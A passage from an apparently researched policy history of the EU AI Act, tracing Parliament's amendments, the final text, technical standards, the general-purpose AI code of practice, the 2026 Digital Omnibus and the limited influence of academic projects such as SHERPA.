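Parliament replaced the Commission's word "user" with "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The expert group had used "deployer" in the same sense in 2019, although the word was already common in the industry. Parliament then required deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it, a duty the Commission had rejected in 2021.

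The table compares Parliament's version with *Article 27* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Deployers of all systems on the list of sensitive uses, except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance; same exception |
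| Legal check | Verify that the use complies with fundamental rights law | None |
| Environment | Assess foreseeable harm | None |
| Response to risks | Detailed plan to reduce them | Measures to take if the harm occurs |
| If there is no adequate plan | Do not use the system; tell the provider and the authority | No rule |
| People affected | Involve their representatives as far as possible, with six weeks for bodies to respond; small companies exempt | No duty |
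| Authority | Notify it during the assessment | Send it the results |

Under Parliament's version, the private company with the hiring tool would have had to examine the risk to women before using it. Without a detailed plan to deal with the gap in shortlisting rates, the company could not have used the tool. The negotiators narrowed this duty, and under Article 27 the same company has to do an assessment only if it provides a public service. A public hospital with the same tool must describe the risk and its planned response and send the results to the authority, after which it can start using the tool.

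In September 2023, while the talks were under way, academics tried to protect Parliament's version. The Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, published an open letter initiated by Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University, Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin and the Hub's Vincenzo Tiani. More than 150 professors had signed by 27 September, according to ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency. They feared that the negotiators would water the assessment down, and wanted it to cover both public and private organisations. They made four specific requests:

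- clear criteria for assessing the effects on rights;
- public summaries of the results;
- participation of the people affected, especially vulnerable people;
- a role for independent public authorities in the assessment or in audits.

The signatories got part of what they wanted. The final article lists what an assessment must contain, and the AI Office has to write a questionnaire to help deployers, but neither the article nor its recital sets a level of harm that would be unacceptable. Article 27 does not require deployers to publish their assessments, though the 2024 text required public authorities to enter a summary in the EU database when they registered a system. Under Recital 96, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups. The market surveillance authority receives the results but has no role in the assessment.

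On 28 September more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, also called for mandatory impact assessments, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. In an October letter to Parliament's rapporteurs, published by Amnesty International (2023), campaigners described the assessments as one of Parliament's "key achievements". Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, asked in November that the duty to carry them out still cover private companies, but the negotiators did not follow that advice.

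Parliament had adopted the assessment three months before the academics' letter, so the letter cannot have put it into the law. The letter may have helped to keep some version of it there, but campaigners and equality bodies may have too, and no published evidence separates their effects. The Hub described many signatories as people whom governments and international institutions already consulted, but this does not show that those bodies listened. The letter is better evidence of the limits of academic influence, since the negotiators weakened the assessment on nearly every point the professors raised.

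The expert group has an earlier claim to the idea, because ALTAI began with a rights assessment. But ALTAI was not the only source, as the campaign group Avaaz (2023) cited it alongside guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Article 27 also differs from ALTAI in content. ALTAI's questions concern particular rights, while Article 27 mostly requires deployers to describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and who will supervise it. Questionnaires were already familiar in data protection, so the AI Office's questionnaire template is not good evidence of borrowing from ALTAI.

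SHERPA's proposal was broader. Its recommendations had listed human rights as one of seven types of impact assessment on which a common method could build, along with types such as environmental and socio-economic. SHERPA also wanted the Commission to fund research on how to measure impacts. Article 27 includes no measures of impact.

In 2021 the Commission argued that data protection assessments could cover much of what a rights assessment would. The 2024 text of Article 27 made the rights assessment a complement to the data protection assessment. The newer wording moves partway back towards the Commission's view by letting a deployer refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them.

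### Complaints and explanations

SHERPA and SIENNA had asked Parliament in May 2020 for an easy way to complain, and SHERPA had regretted that the Commission's proposal lacked one. Parliament added a right to an explanation and a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Under the final Act, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people can ask a deployer to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that seriously affects them.

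A woman rejected by the hiring tool would therefore have more rights than under the 2021 draft. She could learn the main reasons for her rejection, but might not learn that the tool shortlisted a smaller share of women than of men.

Parliament's amendment would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system at work. This resembles ALTAI's question about consulting workers and unions. The final Act only requires employers to inform those representatives.

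The funded projects had asked the right institution for a complaints procedure. As with Parliament's 2020 resolution, though, the resemblance between their request and the change is too general to show that they caused it.

### AI literacy

Parliament's Article 4b introduced "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. It would have required the EU and national governments to promote literacy across society, through education and retraining, so that the public could exercise "democratic control" over AI. It would also have required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about the systems they worked with.

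The negotiators kept the second part in Article 4, which required companies to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate systems for them. The wording follows Parliament's closely, but the negotiators added "to their best extent". They dropped the duty on governments and moved democratic control to a recital. Lawmakers amended the article again in 2026.

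Article 4 was unusual because it applied to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. To comply, the hiring company might have to teach its recruiters that a low score is a prediction based on earlier applications and that the tool may reject good candidates. It would not have to teach applicants anything, although Parliament's definition of literacy had included people affected by AI.

The expert group and SHERPA had both recommended education or training, but neither proposal has the distinctive features of Parliament's article, such as a duty that varies with the employee's experience and the people affected by the system. The amendment also does not name a source. The evidence therefore shows only a loose resemblance, and general concern about digital skills is enough to explain the idea.

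### The definition of AI

The definition of AI determines which products the law covers, so a small change in its wording can matter more than a new duty. *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the expert group's 2019 definition in full. The table compares the main elements of that definition with the later legal texts.

| Text | What counts as AI |
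|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | Systems designed by humans that perceive their environment, reason about the data and choose the best action for a complex goal |
| Commission, 2021 | Software that uses a technique on an attached list and produces outputs for goals set by humans |
| Parliament, 2023 | A "machine-based system" with some autonomy that produces outputs for explicit or implicit goals |
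| Final Act, 2024 | A "machine-based system" with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs, and may adapt after deployment |

The Commission had cited the group's definition in the White Paper but did not use it in the proposal. The proposal instead defined AI by a list of techniques, which the Commission would have the power to update. Parliament removed both the list and the power. It wanted a definition in line with the work of international organisations, and GALA reports that it followed the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, shortly before the provisional deal, and the definition in the final text is nearly identical to the revised version.

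A recruiter might write a simple program that gives applicants one point for each year of experience and two for a degree. The 2021 proposal might have counted this program as AI because its list of AI techniques included systems built on rules and knowledge. The final definition probably does not cover it, since the program infers nothing and lawmakers explained in a recital that they did not mean to cover rules written entirely by people. The program could still disadvantage women who have taken career breaks, but the Act's duties would not apply to it.

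In Access Now's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*, more than 110 organisations asked lawmakers to keep the definition of AI broad. The law firm Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) lists the definition among the concepts that Parliament revisited or narrowed. The case for the narrower definition is that developers of ordinary software would otherwise have to pay to comply with rules meant for systems whose behaviour is harder to predict.

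SHERPA did not propose its own definition of AI. Stahl and colleagues used the expert group's, doubted that anyone could settle the definition permanently, and wanted a future agency to keep it up to date. The expert group therefore reached the second level of influence in 2020, but its influence fell when the OECD's wording replaced its own.

### A central body for AI

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to create an agency for robotics and AI. According to Stahl and colleagues, the Commission thought this unnecessary and instead offered a high-level advisory body, which became the expert group.

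In 2020, SHERPA researchers compared seven earlier proposals for new regulators, including the European Parliament's agency and a British digital authority. They found good arguments for and against a new regulator. A single body could combine technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and a truly independent one could demand to see how an algorithm works. But it might duplicate the work of existing regulators, burden small companies, give false assurance about unsafe systems or come under the control of the industry it supervised.

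They then drafted terms of reference, a document that sets out a body's purpose, tasks and structure. Thirteen members of SHERPA's stakeholder board discussed the draft in March 2020, and a focus group of five experts discussed it in June. Ten more experts, including a member of parliament and people from European institutions, commented on a revised version in August and September. These consultations involved few people, but they were suited to finding faults in the design, and they put the project in contact with people who worked in policy.

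In its November 2020 policy brief *A European Agency for AI*, the SHERPA project asked the EU institutions to include an independent agency in the coming law. The agency would advise lawmakers, set benchmarks for enforcement, identify possible red lines and run an alert system for AI risks. Stahl and colleagues add that it should have legal personality, so that it could act in its own name, and be "more than a gathering of national regulators". The Commission would sit on the agency's management board without a vote.

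In 2021 the Commission proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board made up of national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data. The Commission would chair the Board, set its agenda and approve its rules of procedure. The Board could give advice but would have no staff or legal personality of its own.

In November 2022 Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to replace the Board with an AI Office that would have its own legal personality, funding and staff. They had support from business as well as campaigners. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, argued in *The case for an EU AI Agency* that a central body could help its members with the rules and make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, though it acknowledged concerns about the budget.

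Parliament adopted the rapporteurs' idea in June 2023. Its AI Office would be "an independent body of the Union" in Brussels, with a management board, an executive director and an advisory forum. The Commission would have no vote, as in SHERPA's plan, but the European Data Protection Board, which SHERPA had studied, already worked that way. Most of the other features the two plans shared are standard for EU agencies, and SHERPA had designed its structure to match theirs.

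Parliament's plan gave each national authority one vote on the management board, whereas SHERPA wanted Parliament, the Commission and the Council to appoint the members. Parliament also left out SHERPA's scientific committee and alert system. Parliament had first asked for an agency three years before SHERPA designed one, so SHERPA probably got the idea from Parliament. By SHERPA's own account, its researchers also consulted a draft Parliament report while revising their terms of reference.

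Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office, but the negotiators kept only the name and made the office part of the Commission. The Commission set it up by its own decision on 24 January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the Act. The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and specifies that every reference to the office means the Commission. A board of national representatives advises on how to apply the law, and companies and campaigners can comment through an advisory forum.

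The Commission also promotes investment in European AI, so an office under its control may find it harder to act against a European company than an agency with its own legal personality would. But such an office can use the Commission's staff and legal powers from the first day, while an agency takes time to set up.

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs: a body inside the Commission, a separate agency, and a combination in which agencies work closely with a Commission department. The researchers, who include Luciano Floridi, a former member of the expert group, think the combination would be the most robust because it balances the Commission's control with an agency's independence. The article appeared after lawmakers had decided the matter.

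The Act has a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. SHERPA's scientific committee and alert system were broadly similar, but SHERPA designed its alerts for all AI systems and for risks to life and health. Without a citation or distinctive shared wording, the resemblance is weak evidence that SHERPA influenced the Act.

### Prohibitions added after 2021

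Parliament made its largest changes to the list of bans, widening all four that the Commission had proposed and adding others. The negotiators then restored some exceptions, mostly for the police.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban extended to private organisations | Same |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban on police use, with exceptions |
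| Searches of recorded footage | Ban, unless a court approves a search for a serious crime | Allowed as high-risk, with approval for searches for suspects |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Ban on predictions from profiling or past behaviour | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Recognising emotions | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Ban in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
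| Sorting people by bodily features | Ban for sensitive or protected traits | Ban on inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions |
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras for databases | Ban on untargeted collection | Same |

The law's ban on social scoring went further than the Commission's 2021 proposal by covering private companies. A telecommunications company that lowered a customer's service because of unrelated social behaviour could now break the ban. But lawmakers kept the Commission's conditions for when the ban applies, so some scoring remains legal for both governments and companies.

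The evidence that the expert group influenced the later bans is much weaker than the evidence that it influenced the original ban on scoring. The group had warned against unjustified biometric tracking but had not asked for bans on emotion recognition or building databases of faces. SHERPA had raised concerns about some of the same uses in 2020 without proposing these particular bans.

The EU's data protection bodies are a more likely source. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for bans on facial recognition in public places, most emotion recognition, and sorting people by their biometric data. Parliament added a reference to this opinion in the Act's opening lines. Campaign groups had been making similar demands since before the Act was proposed, and Equinet and ENNHRI were still asking for a clear ban on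 predictive policing in November 2023.

Academic critics may have influenced one further amendment. In a recital, Parliament called for a ban on exporting prohibited systems, which would have closed a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out in 2021. Campaigners had raised the same problem, however, so the similarity does not establish that the academics influenced Parliament. The final Act does not include the export ban.

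In a joint statement published by Amnesty International (2021), campaigners also objected that the proposal let the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses but included no way to update the list of bans. The final Act requires the Commission to review the bans regularly, but only a new law can change them, as happened in 2026.

In April 2024 a coalition of campaign groups criticised the AI Act in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The coalition had wanted lawmakers "bold enough to draw red lines". The Act contains more bans than either the expert group or the Commission had proposed, but its police exceptions were a defeat when measured against the coalition's own demands and Parliament's version.

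### What nobody had prepared for

The rules on general-purpose models have no counterpart in the advice of 2018–2021. The expert group and the funded projects had studied AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, and the Commission's risk tiers also classified systems by purpose. A language model that can write a letter, summarise a medical file or rank applicants does not fit into one tier, because its developer may not know what customers will use it for.

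The problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models". Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data for bias, involve independent experts in testing and register the model. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

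Researchers at Stanford University in California influenced this part of the text. In 2021 they had introduced the term "foundation models" for models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's definition uses the same phrase. The match is closer than any between the funded projects' reports and the Act, although the negotiators later replaced the term with "general-purpose AI models".

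The final Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose such a risk. Novelli and colleagues thought this threshold was already becoming outdated in 2024 because smaller models were growing more capable.

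These rules brought back two of the expert group's neglected subjects. One was the environment, which the Commission had considered too vague for binding duties in 2021. Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to reduce and record their energy use. The final Act requires providers only to include energy consumption in their technical documentation, which doesn't oblige them to save energy but gives officials a figure they can request.

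The other was loss of control over advanced AI, which Metzinger had tried to keep in the ethics guidelines. In a recital on systemic risk, lawmakers mention problems of control, failures of alignment with human intentions, and models that copy themselves. But by 2023 AI companies, governments and many researchers were discussing these risks publicly, so lawmakers did not need the group's December 2018 draft to learn about them.

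## Putting the law into practice, 2024–2026

By December 2026 the AI Act applied only in part. The rules on general-purpose models were in force, as were the bans and the duty on AI literacy (since February 2025) and most disclosure duties (since August 2026). But lawmakers had postponed the fundamental rights impact assessment and the high-risk requirements, which the Commission derived from the expert group's ethics guidelines. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

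Meanwhile, engineers on standards committees and academics drafting a code of practice have been working out what the duties mean in detail.

### Technical standards

In May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the Act, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is writing an AI trustworthiness framework, whose name resembles the expert group's central term, "trustworthy AI".

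The framework follows the Act more closely than it follows the seven requirements. It will contain general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular sectors or uses, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the register of the German standards institute DIN. Its first three parts cover logging, accuracy and robustness, and human oversight, each the subject of a separate article of the Act. All three also appear in the ethics guidelines. But none of these parts is about fairness, redress or the environment, and the framework mainly addresses organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. The seven requirements therefore reached the framework after lawmakers had narrowed them.

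| Standard | Duty it covers | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Listed in the Official Journal, October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for comment, May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft out for comment, May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In preparation since May 2025 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published, September |

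In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) compare the seven requirements with the Act's high-risk duties and call the two "closely aligned". This is fair for data governance, transparency, oversight and robustness, but their list of duties has no entry for societal and environmental well-being.

JTC 21 has also planned guidelines on tools for handling ethical issues throughout an AI system's life and a document on impact assessment, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on standards. The guidelines are the closest in subject to SHERPA and SIENNA's ethics by design. But the committee planned the guidelines as a technical specification and the impact assessment document as a technical report, and neither can give a company the presumption of conformity. The ethical material therefore has less legal weight,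 as do the principles in Recital 27.

Work on the standards ran late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure so that a draft approved at the public enquiry stage could be published without a further formal vote. They called this an "exceptional and temporary measure" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The committee also set strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

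EN 18286, on quality management, became the first harmonised standard under the Act. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. The original starting date for the high-risk duties, 2 August, had already passed. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act, so a hiring tool could satisfy every customer and still fail to meet it.

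### Who writes the standards

The members of JTC 21 are mostly experts sent by national standards bodies, and countries vote on the drafts. Another 17 organisations have partner or liaison status and can comment. They include the trade union confederation ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. During a public enquiry, anyone in a participating country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. But commenting on a long technical draft takes time and expertise, which companies can pay for more easily than campaigners can.

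Outsiders have trouble checking the balance of interests. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the standards organisations do not have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The group also claimed that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. In January 2025, it published its own count, which showed that a little over half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies.

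That share is similar to industry's share of the expert group, which campaigners had criticised in 2019. But the Commission published the names of that group's members, so journalists could count the seats and look up who had funded the academics.

The Commission replied to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 12 February 2026 and let her staff inspect documents. On 27 November she asked it to be more transparent about the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then the first standard was complete and several others were in draft.

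### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Academics had a much more direct role in the rules for general-purpose models. The Act gave the AI Office until May 2025 to arrange a voluntary code of practice explaining how providers could meet their duties.

The AI Office invited applications from independent experts in the summer of 2024, and on 30 September it named chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on assessing risks, and Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures to reduce them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament working at Stanford, led the group on companies' internal governance. The selection criteria included expertise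 and independence from the companies the code would cover.

Bengio had spoken at the funded projects' joint conference in 2021, but none of the projects' coordinators became a chair. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair, was the lead author of the Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation models".

The chairs had more control over the code than any member of the expert group had over its texts, because the group had worked by consensus. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the code, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

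In the first draft of the code, the chairs included large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. In the third draft, they made assessing it optional. The final code requires providers to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for further risks in a broader category, which still includes fundamental rights.

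The expert group's priorities had been almost the reverse in 2019, when it made non-discrimination part of one of its seven requirements and cut its discussion of loss of control to part of a footnote.

Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against the change in the third draft. Industry may have influenced the change, since the AI Office held separate workshops where model providers met the chairs. The monitoring groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised this access in April 2025. The US government also wrote to the Commission that month to object to the code. The letter came too late to have caused the change, although American officials had criticised European technology rules before.

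The chairs also had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but small, simple models can discriminate too. The published drafts do not show whether the legal argument or the companies' objections mattered more.

Most of the largest American developers signed the final code, as did the French company Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

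The code has limited legal force. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lawmakers noted that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity. They also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code through an implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

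Commitment 8 of the GPAI Code of Practice requires companies to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission study published in October 2026, analyses what these requirements mean and includes a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

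SHERPA's idea of ethics officers was similar to the commitment, but other safety-critical industries are a more likely source, because the study compares the commitment's measures with their practices. The commitment is also narrower than SHERPA's idea, because it concerns the management of severe risks.

### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The Act also gives independent experts a lasting role through its scientific panel. The Commission's rules of March 2025 provide for up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and must be independent of AI providers. They advise the AI Office on general-purpose models and help it develop ways to evaluate them.

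By November 2026 the panel's chair was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and its vice-chair was Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. Both took part in the second meeting of the Act's advisory forum, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. National governments can also call on the panel, and since the Omnibus any fees they pay must match the Commission's rate.

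The advisory forum, which represents outside interests, first met on 19 June 2026. On 16 November it elected two co-chairs for two-year terms: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, for non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, for commercial members. The 2018 expert group had a single chair, a former Nokia executive, so campaigners have a stronger formal position in the forum. The AI Office still proposes the subjects it wants advice on, and in November it offered a choice between AI companions and AI agents.

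### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled this out. On 19 November, however, the Commission proposed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems as part of a wider package of changes to digital laws.

Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package so that they could adopt them before 2 August 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline and eight months after it was proposed, while the original Act had taken more than three years.

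| Subject | Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed sensitive uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Measures to ensure a "sufficient level" | Measures to support its development |
| Systems in high-risk areas that their providers consider low-risk | Registration | Registration with less information |
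| Sexual images of real people without consent | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Only for providers of high-risk systems | Also for deployers, and for other AI systems and models |

Postponing the high-risk rules gives the standards bodies and national authorities time to catch up. It also exempts more systems, because the rules generally do not apply to those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

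If the supplier of the hiring tool sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the requirements on data, documentation or oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption depends on what counts as the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has a test for when an update turns a system into a new one, but none for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. The Omnibus preamble refers to units of the same "type and model". That is easier to establish for lifts than for software that a supplier configures differently for each customer.

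The Commission had proposed replacing companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and itself to encourage it. Lawmakers kept the companies' duty but weakened it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the article now states that they need not guarantee any particular level. The hiring company must still do something for its recruiters, such as offer a course, but need not ensure that they all reach a certain standard.

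Governments and the Commission must now support these efforts, including by providing practical examples. The requirement restores a little of the public duty that Parliament wanted in 2023 but lost in the negotiations.

Some AI systems used in high-risk areas are exempt from the high-risk duties because they pose no significant risk. An example might be a program that only converts job applications into a common format. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but must register exempt systems in the EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. Lawmakers kept it as "crucial" for public accountability, but dropped the requirements to summarise the provider's reasons and list the countries where the system is available. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but members of the public who see that a provider has claimed the exemption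 can no longer see why.

In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies advised keeping both the registration requirement and companies' AI literacy duty. The final text is closer to their advice than to the Commission's proposal, so they are a more plausible influence than any body that advised on AI ethics before 2021.

The Commission's proposal did not include the new ban on "nudification" either. This ban covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and a separate ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either ban by selling a system for producing such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system to produce such material. The nudification ban therefore mainly requires providers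 of general image generators to install safeguards, such as filters and refusal training.

Neither the expert group nor the funded projects had proposed this ban. Lawmakers said they added it because such systems had spread since 2024, which shows that they can still add prohibitions when a new harm becomes visible.

The employer using the hiring tool, as well as the supplier, may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if several conditions are met, including deleting the data afterwards. The new article permits employers to look for bias but does not require it. A public equality body investigating the gap between the tool's shortlisting rates can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary.

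The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, the office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect premises and fine companies. Lawmakers added that it "shall be allocated adequate resources". The office is now closer to the strong central body that SHERPA asked for in 2020, though it is still part of the Commission. The need to supervise very large technology companies is enough to explain the change without any influence from SHERPA.

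### Research on simplification

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) is the most detailed study in the simplification debate. Philipp Hacker also co-wrote the 2024 article comparing designs for the AI Office. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

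Researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most of them 38 to 55 minutes long, and a workshop with 15 participants. The participants came from companies of different sizes and from civil society. Two researchers then grouped the statements into themes without starting from a fixed theory.

Companies mostly supported the Act's aims but struggled to work out whether their systems were high-risk, who was responsible when several firms contributed to a system, and how to avoid documenting the same thing under several laws. Civil society organisations feared that simplification would weaken rights and wanted to close loopholes, especially in biometric surveillance. Both groups wanted guidance and standards soon. Hacker and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should clarify the rules and remove overlaps without weakening protection.

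Fifteen interviews can identify kinds of problems, but not how common or expensive they are. The researchers chose participants for variety, not as a representative sample. Most high-risk duties had also not yet begun, so companies were largely describing what they expected. The findings therefore make a stronger case for clearer guidance than for any particular cut to the law.

The study's preface mentions the Commission's proposal of 19 November, so the published version came too late to shape that proposal, but it could have influenced Parliament and the Council. Hacker and colleagues recommended moving more products from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, where sector laws take the lead. Lawmakers then moved machinery from Section A to Section B, although the title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025)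 does not list the machinery law among those to be amended.

This match is closer than most between the funded projects' reports and the Act. But machinery manufacturers had an interest in the same change and their own access to lawmakers. The study also recorded what companies were already asking for, so it may have passed on industry's view as well as the researchers'.

In the preamble, lawmakers justified the weaker AI literacy duty by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and data showing an extra burden on small companies, but they did not identify the data.

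### Researchers as drafters and as helpers

The chairs of the code of practice had a kind of access to the code that SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT never had to the Act. Companies sign the text the chairs wrote, and the AI Office needed it to meet its obligations under the Act. The chairs' influence on the code's content reaches the fourth level, because other chairs would have written a different code.

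This access brought pressure, because the chairs had to negotiate with the companies whose signatures they needed. Few companies had reason to lobby against a SHERPA deliverable, so the funded projects were freer to make unpopular proposals, such as rules for all AI.

The closest parallel in the earlier projects is SIENNA's guidance on ethics by design, because in both cases officials asked named researchers to fill a gap.

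Horizon Europe now gives some researchers a similar opening in technical standards by funding StandICT.eu, which pays European specialists to take part in standards work. In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), one of these specialists reports contributing to the working draft. JTC 21 circulated the draft on 12 November 2024, and national experts had until 10 December to comment. This account is good evidence that public research money helped pay for the drafting, though it does not identify which passages the specialist wrote.

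Other Horizon Europe projects help companies to comply. CERTAIN, which began in 2025, is developing tools and guidance for organisations preparing for certification under the AI Act and related laws. Irigoyen and colleagues' overview of methods for assessing AI risk serves a similar purpose but had other public funding, including money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and Spanish research grants.

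Researchers in SHERPA and SIENNA had asked what the law should require, while these researchers mostly take the requirements as given and look for ways to meet them. Companies can use this newer work more easily, but the delay has made it harder to test because authorities cannot enforce the high-risk requirements before December 2027. Until then, researchers cannot find out whether a company that follows their methods would pass an inspection.

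## What studies show about academic influence

Most research on who shaped the AI Act concerns companies, campaign groups or the expert group. Researchers have paid little attention to SHERPA, SIENNA and PANELFIT. Few studies examine how the final Act relates to earlier EU ethics and policy documents. Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia (2024), in *The EU AI Act’s Alignment within the European Union’s Regulatory Framework*, searched several databases for work on this question from 2021 to 2024 and found only seven relevant publications.

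### Who answered the 2020 consultation

The Commission's consultation on the White Paper is the best source on what different groups wanted, because everyone answered the same questions. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) narrowed the 1,216 responses to 505 by removing 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU.

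Each respondent rated two sets of six items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The first set covered worries about AI, such as safety risks, breaches of fundamental rights and discrimination. The second covered binding requirements, such as good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set and used a statistical model to predict a typical score for each group.

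| Group | Share of the 505 responses | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 16.8% | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Companies and business associations | 39.8% | 3.92 | 4.18 |
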